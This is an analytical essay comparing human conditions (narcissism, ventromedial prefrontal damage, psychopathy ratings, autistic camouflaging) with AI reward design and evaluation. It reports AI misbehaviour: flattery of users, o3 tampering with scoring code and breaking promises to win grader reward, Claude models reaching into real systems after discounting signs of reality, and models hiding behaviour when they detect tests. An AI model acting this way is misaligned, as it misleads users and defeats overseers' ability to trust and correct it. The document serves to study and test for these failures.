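Suppose a friend plans to put his savings into a restaurant, and the agent can see that it will fail. If it praises the plan, he will be delighted with it (m = 2), but it foresees his misery later (e = −4). If it warns him, he will be annoyed (m = −1) but keep his money (e = 0). With f = 0.5 and a = 2 as before, and assuming that he never blames the agent for its advice, the rewards are:

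| Agent | Praise the plan | Warn him |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary (w_S = 1, w_A = 1) | −2 | −1 |
| Narcissistic template (w_S = 0.05, w_A = 3) | 5.8 | −3 |
| Strong approval, ordinary sympathy (w_S = 1, w_A = 3) | 2 | −3 |

Only the ordinary agent warns him. The third agent cares just as much about his misery, but its desire for approval outweighs that concern. A developer who looked only for missing sympathy would therefore overlook the third agent, even though it gives the same bad advice as an agent without sympathy.

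If the plan were good, all three agents would praise it. Many requests to an assistant are like this, because the answer that pleases people also helps them.

### Liked at first

Studies of first impressions suggest that testers might even prefer the faulty agent. In 1998, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus had small groups of students meet for weekly discussions. Students who scored high on narcissism made a good impression at the first meeting, but by the seventh their groups rated them negatively.

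Leckelt and colleagues (2015) filmed 311 people meeting in small groups over three weeks to find out why narcissistic people become less popular over time. People who sought admiration were more popular at first, because they were expressive and others saw them as assertive, but this advantage shrank. Those who treated others as rivals grew less popular, as their arrogant or aggressive behaviour made them seem untrustworthy.

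A longer test period could still fail to expose these traits in a designed agent. Much of what gives people away over time is rivalry, and Byrnes would leave spite and the urge to pick fights out of the reward function. An agent without them would have no reward for attacking its critics and might stay charming indefinitely. Its flattery would still do harm, but people who liked it might never complain.

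### Flattery in language models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse poor decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

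Myra Cheng and colleagues later measured flattery in 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Newer models may flatter less, but a better model would not remove the raters' preference for flattery.

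None of this shows that the models want to be liked. Byrnes thinks language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Training on ratings could also produce flattery directly, without the model representing anyone's opinion.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's output. A model that pursues high scores and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore had to create situations in which the two would behave differently.

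They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the model was seeking reward.

The grader and the users had to have opposite preferences, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models sometimes assumed the others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models could recognise stated preferences as a sign of a test. One model called a stated grader preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders.

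They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. Which side they took in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less.

Another experiment made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the task only by using it.

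| Broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test under that condition would have favoured the late version, even though its honesty depended more on its beliefs about the grader. Results were similar when the models had a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

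This is strong evidence about these versions of o3, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. As a check, the researchers built models to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party. It worked less well for the model built to please users, which still leaned toward the grader on three of the four evaluations.

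Højmark's definition of reward-seeking covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal. Neither kind needs anything like human pride, and both behave more like Byrnes's robot with the reward button than like a person who wants to be admired.

### Setting approval against welfare

Testers' approval is a poor way to detect an excessive desire for approval, because the fault raises the score. If a developer builds twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one testers like best, this selection favours a high w_A. Training on the same ratings would then teach that agent to please testers more effectively. Adding more testers would make the average rating more precise but would not remove this bias.

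A better test would give the agent cases like the restaurant, where pleasing someone harms them, and score what happens to the person instead of how they feel about the agent. It should also include cases where the welcome answer is right, so that an agent can't pass by discouraging everything.

An agent that praised the restaurant might have other reasons, such as misjudging the plan or thinking that the owner had already made up his mind. The developer could check by asking the agent to assess the same plan for a bank, without showing the owner the answer. If it predicts failure to the bank but success to the owner, it did not misjudge the plan.

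Warning the owner would not prove concern either, because the agent might expect its developers to admire frankness. The developer could use Højmark's method to train one copy to believe that its testers value frankness and another to believe that they value reassurance. An agent that cares about the owner should warn him in both cases. However, Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will keep working on more capable models, which may detect the altered beliefs and hide what they would otherwise do.

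## Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex: knowing norms without acting on them

An agent could care about other people and know how it should treat them, yet choose as if it did neither. The closest human parallel is some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They can often explain what a sensible or considerate person would do, but make very bad decisions themselves.

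### Patient EVR

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he was prudent and responsible until age 35, when surgery for a brain tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides. Afterwards he lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, and an ill-advised business venture bankrupted him. His marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

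Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy". The name is misleading because people who suffer this damage as adults rarely steal or become violent. Their decisions usually hurt them more than anyone else.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of social norms. They asked him, for example, how two people could settle a disagreement over what to watch on television, and whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. He did at least as well as the comparison group. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio recalls that after listing many good options, EVR said he still would not know what to do. During the test he only had to think of options, but in life he also had to choose one and deal with the consequences.

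EVR is an unusually clear case, but other patients do show gaps in social understanding. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which patients with this damage found fewer workable solutions to open-ended problems, such as how to deal with an angry friend at a party. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion.

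Other kinds of social learning are less impaired. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2025), 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex had to learn whether two strangers preferred a small reward soon or a larger one later. The patients predicted the strangers' choices correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 81 to 85% for healthy people.

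### Reactions to events and reactions to thoughts

Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, looked for the problem in patients' bodily reactions by measuring skin conductance, which rises slightly when arousal makes a person sweat. The patients reacted normally to a loud noise. But when they only looked at emotionally charged pictures, such as images of mutilated bodies, they responded much less than other people did. When they had to describe the pictures aloud, their responses were much closer to normal.

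Like Meffert's offenders, the patients seem able to react, but just seeing the picture does not make them do so. However, *Frontal lobe lesions and electrodermal activity* reports almost the opposite pattern in patients with various kinds of frontal damage. Their skin responses were weaker than other people's during a reaction-time task but similar under passive conditions.

Patients can also lack the reaction when they clearly have the knowledge. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, four patients with ventromedial damage recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin conductance did not differ between those faces and strangers' faces.

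*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) explains such findings with a theory of how emotion guides decisions. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance, loses it and feels sick about it. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that feeling. When another charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the link brings back the bodily reaction, or the brain's representation of it. This signal, called a somatic (bodily) marker, marks the loan as a bad idea, sometimes before she is aware of the signal, so she can reject the loan without working through every possible outcome.

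Without the link, she would still remember losing the money, but the memory would not make her feel anything. She would have to compare her options by logic alone, which is slow and works poorly when the future is uncertain.

The hypothesis fits well with Byrnes's idea that thoughts can produce reward and punishment. Schneider and Koenigs describe a later version in which the region is needed for emotional reactions to thoughts and memories, but not to things that are present. An agent with a similar fault would be upset by a friend in tears but unmoved by the thought that its plan will make a friend cry.

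### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio and his colleagues developed a card game to test the hypothesis. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and choose cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. Players are not told how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

| | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
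| Decks A and B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Decks C and D | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players sampled all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. The six patients kept choosing mainly from A and B until they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In a further experiment, healthy players' skin conductance began to rise just before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients showed no such warning response, although they reacted normally when they lost money.

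Damasio thinks the warning response helps people avoid the bad decks before they know which ones are bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) disputed this. They questioned players in more detail and found that most could say which decks were better by the time they began choosing well, so conscious knowledge could explain their choices.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) offered another explanation for the patients' losses. The bad decks begin with a run of large wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble giving up an early preference.

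Schneider and Koenigs note that damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes can also lower scores on the task, although a study of 344 people linked poor performance most strongly to ventromedial damage. They also point out that the somatic marker hypothesis does not explain why patients form false memories or why they often become more irritable. A loss of emotional signals would not by itself make people angrier, yet patients are more likely to reject unfair offers in bargaining games, even though this leaves them with less money.

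The gambling task can also miss real difficulties. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man whose injury closely resembled Gage's. Gage was a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848. Standard tests, including the gambling task, did not detect E.L.'s problems with decisions. Unlike Gage, E.L. showed no change in personality, so even a severe frontal injury does not always alter social behaviour.

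### Damage before a child learns the norms

In 1999, researchers at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered frontal damage in early childhood. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and the man had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who developed normally, and both had normal intelligence. From the age of three, the woman hardly responded to punishment. Later, both lied often, stole, could not keep a job and showed little guilt.

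Like adults with later damage, the two chose badly in the gambling task and had no warning response. Unlike EVR, they also did poorly on social and moral questions. They thought of few ways to resolve a conflict, and they approached moral dilemmas mainly as a matter of avoiding punishment, which is more typical of a ten-year-old.

A natural explanation is that EVR learned the norms over 35 years in which praise, blame and other people's distress affected him normally, and that the damage then stopped him from using what he knew. If those reactions never worked properly in the two younger patients, they would have had much less to learn from. This suggests that a social drive has to work while a person is growing up, and that restoring it later might leave large gaps in their knowledge of norms.

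Other explanations are possible. Both patients also had trouble learning rules from feedback in non-social puzzles, so their difficulty went beyond social norms. The man's damage was only on the right side and extended beyond the ventromedial region. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an eight-year-old whose social and emotional abilities were largely preserved despite damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes. That child may still have difficulties later, since the man's problems became much worse after he left school. Schneider and Koenigs cite other people with early damage whose histories were similar to those of the Iowa patients, but such cases are rare.

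The lesson about timing may not apply to an AGI. Children learn norms largely by living among people, so an adult's good grasp of them is some evidence that the adult's social drives once worked. An AGI could learn the same norms by reading, so its knowledge would not be evidence that it ever had a working social drive.

### Working for another person's reward

Most early studies of this damage had fewer than ten patients. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 patients, along with 15 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. In each trial, participants could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze a handheld device at 30 to 70% of their maximum strength and earn two to ten. In half the trials they were earning money for themselves, and in the other half for an anonymous person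 they had met briefly at the start.

| Credits earned by patients with ventromedial damage | Compared with people with other damage | Compared with healthy people |
|---|---:|---:|
| For themselves | No difference | 5% fewer (not reliable) |
| For the other person | 24% fewer | 27% fewer |

The patients could therefore make an effort when they benefited from it, but did so less often for someone else. In studies where people divide money, giving less also means keeping more, so a stingy patient might just value money more. Lockwood's participants gained no money by refusing to squeeze for the other person, although they saved themselves the effort.

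Lockwood and colleagues used a model to estimate how steeply effort reduced the value of a reward:

value = reward − K × effort²

A higher K means that effort reduces the value of a reward more. K was 2.18 times as high in the patients as in people with other damage when the reward was for the other person, and 1.02 times as high when it was for themselves. For example, if the reward is 6 credits and the effort level is 5, a K of 0.1 makes the offer worth 6 − 0.1 × 5² = 3.5, which is better than resting for one credit. With a K of 0.22, the offer is worth only 0.5, so the person rests.

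A general reluctance to work for the other person could have raised K, because the model has no separate term for it. The higher K therefore does not necessarily mean that the patients minded effort more when it was for someone else. Across all offers, their choices depended less on effort than healthy people's did. They accepted 81% of the easiest offers and 63% of the hardest, compared with 92% and 64% for healthy people.

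After agreeing to squeeze, the patients reached the required force 95% of the time for themselves but only 87% of the time for the other person. Healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time for both. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality", because the patients sometimes chose to help and then did not try hard enough. This difference was clear only when the patients were compared with healthy people, not when they were compared with people who had other brain damage.

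Willingness to help also varied with the location of the damage. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness, while damage slightly further to the side was associated with more willingness than in the other ventromedial patients. Averaging over all the patients therefore hides these opposite effects.

When helping requires no sacrifice, patients with this damage can seem as interested in other people as anyone else. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) gave 13 of these patients the same choice between appearance and feelings as people with amygdala damage. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. These differences were not reliable, but the study was too small to detect differences unless they were fairly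 large. Scheffer and colleagues warn that patients who do well in such a structured task may still fail to show concern in everyday life.

### A social reward that does not reach the choice

In the template, the agent predicts the social reward correctly but gives it little weight when choosing. We can add this to the toy formula with a share, s:

value of an action = own gain + s × predicted social reward

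Suppose that cutting a corner would gain the agent 1 but hurt a friend, producing a sympathy value of −3. If s is 1, the action has a total value of 1 − 3 = −2, and the agent doesn't cut the corner. If s is 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and the agent does. An agent with a weak drive would make the same choice, but the two agents would differ once the friend was hurt.

| Agent | Can it state the norm? | Weight of the friend's pain in the choice | Punishment after the friend is hurt |
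|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| Weak drive | Yes | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Low s | Yes | −0.15 | −3 |

A developer who measured the agent's reward while a friend was suffering would detect a weak drive but not a low s. An agent with a low s might even apologise sincerely. In most designs, the punishment would teach it to choose differently next time. The fault would last only if this learning also failed, as it seems to in the patients who reacted to each loss in the card game and then went back to the same deck. A developer should therefore look for an agent that keeps making the same mistake and is upset each time.

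Lockwood measured her patients' choices and effort but not how they felt about the other person's reward, so her experiment does not show which of these agents they resemble. Their failure to follow through after agreeing to help fits a low s, but they might have agreed out of politeness.

All three agents would pass a question-and-answer test, which has the same weakness as the role play at the Williams syndrome summer camp. A better test would compare how well an agent completes similar tasks for its own benefit and for someone else's. If its success rates were 95% and 87%, like the patients', the developer would need about 200 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

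### Stated values and actions in AI models

Language models can also state a norm and then break it. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that did or did not express those values. The choices often did not match the stated values. But the models were only choosing between written descriptions, so the study did not observe them acting.

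METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a gap between what a model knows and what it does in actual work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its score. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether the user had wanted this, o3 answered no all ten times. The late version of o3 in Højmark's experiment, which often broke its promise about the editing tool, is another example of this gap.

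These models can state norms without following them even if they have nothing like a damaged link. They learn what to say about honesty largely from human writing and training on conversations, but they learn how to finish tasks partly from reinforcement that may score only the result. If cheating raises the score, training can strengthen it without changing what the model says about cheating.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases with more serious consequences. During security tests, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. They came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found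 no attempt to conceal it.

These incidents differ from EVR's case because the models had some reason to think the norm did not apply. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, so a model could object to real attacks and still make this mistake. But a person worried about harming someone would stop and check at the first sign that the company might be real. Any concern the models had about real harm was too weak to make them stop and check.

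A developer could test for this problem by putting the model in a sealed test environment, telling it that everything is simulated, and adding increasingly strong signs that a real company is involved. The developer would then measure how much evidence it takes before the model stops to ask. Asking the model whether it would attack a real company would not reveal the problem.

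## The Psychopathy Checklist: how far trained raters agree outside the laboratory

EVR could describe considerate behaviour well, so an interviewer who relied on his answers would have misjudged him. People being assessed for psychopathy may also be trying to mislead the clinician. Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) therefore requires raters to check what a person tells them against the person's history. Courts and prisons use the checklist widely, so researchers have been able to study how well raters agree about charm or remorse when someone's freedom depends on the score.

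### Interviews and files

The rater compares the person with the manual's description of each of the 20 items and scores the item 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies. Totals run from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off is 30, but some European researchers use 25.

Alongside the interview, raters read collateral records such as police reports, prison and school files, and accounts from relatives. The manual allows raters to score from records alone if the records are detailed enough, but not from an interview alone. Lying and manipulation are items on the checklist, so the people who score highest on those items are the least reliable sources about the others. For example, a man might convince an interviewer that he is devoted to his children when the records show that he has not supported them for ten years.

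### A measure of agreement

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as an intraclass correlation (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the people rated, as opposed to disagreement between raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. With two raters, the simplest version is:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

To get B, take the average of the two scores for each person, then double the variance of those averages. To get W, square the difference between the two scores for each person, halve it, and average the results. Here are three invented cases, each with three prisoners:

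| First rater | Second rater | B | W | ICC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, 20, 30 | 12, 22, 32 | 200 | 2 | .98 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | 200 | 50 | .60 |
| 23, 24, 25 | 25, 26, 27 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the second case, the second rater scores each prisoner ten points higher than the first rater does. An ordinary correlation would be perfect, but the second rater would place two prisoners at or above the cut-off instead of one. In the third case, the raters differ by only two points, yet the ICC is zero because the prisoners are so alike. The ICC can therefore be low because the people rated were similar, even if the raters were careful.

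### Agreement in the field

When researchers train the raters and check their agreement beforehand, intraclass correlations for the total score are usually between about .85 and .90. Results from courts and prisons vary much more.

Joakim Sturup and his colleagues found an ICC of about .70 for prisoners serving life sentences in Sweden. In *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, Miller, Kimonis and colleagues studied American cases that decide whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences end. The ICC was .60 for the PCL-R and .78 for the Static-99, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. In 2008, Daniel Murrie and his colleagues compared the PCL-R scores that opposing experts gave to 23 men in similar Texas cases and found an ICC of only .39.

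The next table shows what these figures could mean for one man. Suppose scores in a prison have a standard deviation of 7.5, and his average score across many raters would be 27, just below the cut-off.

| ICC | Chance that one rater gives him 30 or more |
|---:|---:|
| .87 (typical research) | 13% |
| .70 (Swedish prisoners) | 23% |
| .60 (American proceedings) | 26% |
| .39 (opposing experts in Texas) | 30% |

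Raters can agree well outside research. Dåderman and Hellström (2018), in *Interrater Reliability of Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, found an ICC of .89 in forensic psychiatric evaluations. *Field inter-rater reliability of the psychopathy checklist–revised* used the files of 178 sex offenders whom Canadian prison staff had assessed twice, once on arrival and once on transfer to a treatment centre. Agreement was slightly better than Hare had reported. Working outside a laboratory therefore does not in itself make raters unreliable. The lowest figure comes from experts on opposing sides.

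Opposing sides cannot fully explain the disagreement between raters. Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity* quotes a field study in which agreement was not especially high even between experts on the same side. Some evaluators also tend to give higher scores than others. Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues found such differences in 2014 even after accounting for offenders' self-reported antisocial traits. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* treats this as a reason to train evaluators better.

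### Which items agree worst

Edens, Boccaccini and Johnson (2010), in *Inter‐rater reliability of the PCL‐R total and factor scores*, asked whether raters disagree more about personality than about behaviour, and in general they do. Raters tend to agree least on the Factor 1 items, such as charm and lack of remorse, because these require the most inference. A prisoner who cries while describing his victim, for example, might be remorseful, sorry for himself or acting.

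But in Boccaccini's 2014 results, according to Palo Alto University, the scores that depended most on the evaluator were those for lifestyle, a group of items that includes impulsivity and irresponsibility. These items are supposed to describe behaviour, yet a rater still has to decide how many lost jobs make someone irresponsible. It may be better to distinguish items that a rater can largely settle from a record, such as whether the person broke the terms of a release, from items that need an overall judgment.

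### Scores that favour the side that hired the expert

In Murrie's Texas cases, when opposing experts gave different scores, each expert's score usually favoured the side that had hired them. This could happen even if no expert was swayed, because a prosecutor can choose a psychologist known to give high scores.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out that explanation with an experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop in return for some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. They then randomly assigned 108 experts to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. The experts all scored the same four real cases on the PCL-R and a second risk measure.

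Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much greater on the PCL-R, the more subjective of the two measures.

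The experts scored these cases from files and never met the offenders, so an offender's charm in an interview cannot have caused the bias. Collateral records help prevent an offender from fooling a rater, but they do little to limit the effect of the rater's own leanings.

### The dispute over death sentences

In some American states, jurors deciding between a death sentence and life in prison consider how dangerous the defendant would be in future. For someone who will never be released, this mostly means the risk of violence in prison. In *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (2020), David DeMatteo and colleagues, including Murrie, Boccaccini and Edens, argued that the PCL-R "cannot and should not" be used for this purpose. They objected that raters do not agree well enough, that the scores predict prison violence inconsistently, and that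 the label "psychopath" prejudices jurors.

Mark Olver and colleagues, who included Hare, replied with new data and a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses, arguing that the evidence on reliability and prediction did not support the statement's conclusion. They also called the checklist a distraction from problems with the law and with unqualified evaluators. DeMatteo and colleagues defended their position in *Death Is Different* (2020), and Olver's side answered again in *The PCL–R and capital sentencing*.

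The two sides are partly answering different questions, but the statement's argument is stronger on the use of scores in death penalty sentencing. Scores that somewhat predict violence across thousands of prisoners can still be too imprecise to help decide whether one man should be executed. Good agreement between raters in Canadian prisons also does not show that the two experts in a particular trial would agree.

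In 2021, shortly before a Texas prisoner's execution date, his lawyers filed the statement and an affidavit from Edens with the US Supreme Court. Texas executed the prisoner that month. Larsen's more recent call for courts to abandon the diagnosis goes further than the statement, because he also doubts that psychopathy is a sound category.

### An AI's collateral records

A developer who judges an AGI by talking to it is relying on an interview alone. Ordinary language models can already sound warm or write a moving apology on request, and a brain-like AGI could learn to do the same whatever was in its reward function. Raters struggle to score remorse even in people, whose tears and tone of voice are hard to fake for long.

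The AI equivalents of collateral records are training logs, deployment records and internal access. Training logs show what the agent did at each stage and what it was rewarded for. Deployment records show how it treated people in ordinary work. Internal access lets an outsider question the staff who built it and study unreleased versions. The refund agent that responds only to visible distress would probably sound kind in an interview, but its deployment records could show that it rejects valid claims more often through the web form than on video calls.

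These records can be far more complete than a prison file, which mostly covers what someone noticed and wrote down. However, developers keep retraining their systems, so a record from March may describe an agent that no longer exists in June, whereas a prisoner is still the person who committed the offences in the file. A clean record also means little if the agent never had much to gain by harming anyone.

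*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar case for looking at history. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which tests of the model alone cannot measure, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

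### What AI developers let outsiders see

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence partly as owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

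METR published its first results from inside Anthropic in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not the motives of its models, but the terms of access matter for both questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers move faster.

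OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training and internal use as well as formal tests.

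Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks for its pilot assessment with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists good access to collateral records, including many transcripts from past training runs and the reasoning that models write before they answer. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

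OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

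### Whether the hired-expert effect could recur

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture most resembles the one in Murrie's experiment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

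METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. This removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid offending the company, and a company that approves the evaluator's staff can choose people it likes. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

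In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement with its host is some evidence of independence, but many of the experts in Murrie's experiment probably also believed they were being objective, and their bias became visible only when he compared the two groups.

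A similar bias in AI evaluation could be larger or harder to see, for two reasons. First, the effect was greatest on the more subjective measure, and judgments about whether an AI might escape human control are more subjective than anything on the PCL-R. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring this, so the public has to rely on opaque expert judgment. Second, a trial usually has an expert on each side, whereas an AI company's evaluators rarely face an opposing team with the same evidence. Evaluators could also be biased toward finding danger if their supporters expect them to find it.

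Researchers could measure the effect by repeating Murrie's experiment with AI evaluators. They would give many evaluators the same training logs and transcripts, tell half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare the ratings. In real assessments, a developer could let two teams score the same records independently and publish how far they agreed. Both teams would need to see the unredacted evidence, and someone other than the developer would have to choose at least one team.

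## Camouflaging in autism: learned behaviour that hides a difference

Collateral records can correct a false account of how someone behaves, but they help less when the behaviour itself looks ordinary. Some autistic people learn to act much as non-autistic people do while still finding it hard to work out what others think. Researchers call this camouflaging. Most do it to avoid rejection and bullying, not to gain anything by deceit.

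### Masking and compensation

Researchers disagree about what "camouflaging" covers. Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley (2026), in *Camouflaging and autism*, reviewed 389 studies and found that 59% used several terms for camouflaging interchangeably. Two of those terms are useful to distinguish: masking means hiding a visible sign of autism, for example by holding one's hands still, while compensation means using a different mental process to get round a difficulty.

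*Good social skills despite poor theory of mind* (Livingston, Colvert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who has trouble telling jokes from lies. This person could mask the difficulty by laughing whenever others laugh. To compensate for it, they would need a rule for telling the two apart themselves: if someone laughs while saying something that isn't literally true, it is probably a joke, and if they don't laugh, it is probably a lie.

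Livingston and her colleagues looked for compensation in 136 autistic adolescents aged 10 to 15. Each watched animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels, and explained what was happening. In a one-to-one session, an examiner rated their social behaviour using the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard assessment. Of the 82 who did poorly on the animations, only about half showed many social signs of autism to the examiner.

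| Average score | Few visible signs (42 people) | Many visible signs (40 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding the animations (0–8) | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Social signs of autism | 4.4 | 12.1 |
| Verbal IQ | 93 | 84 |
| Planning, flexibility and self-control (0–100) | 83 | 75 |
| Self-reported anxiety (0–108) | 31 | 23 |

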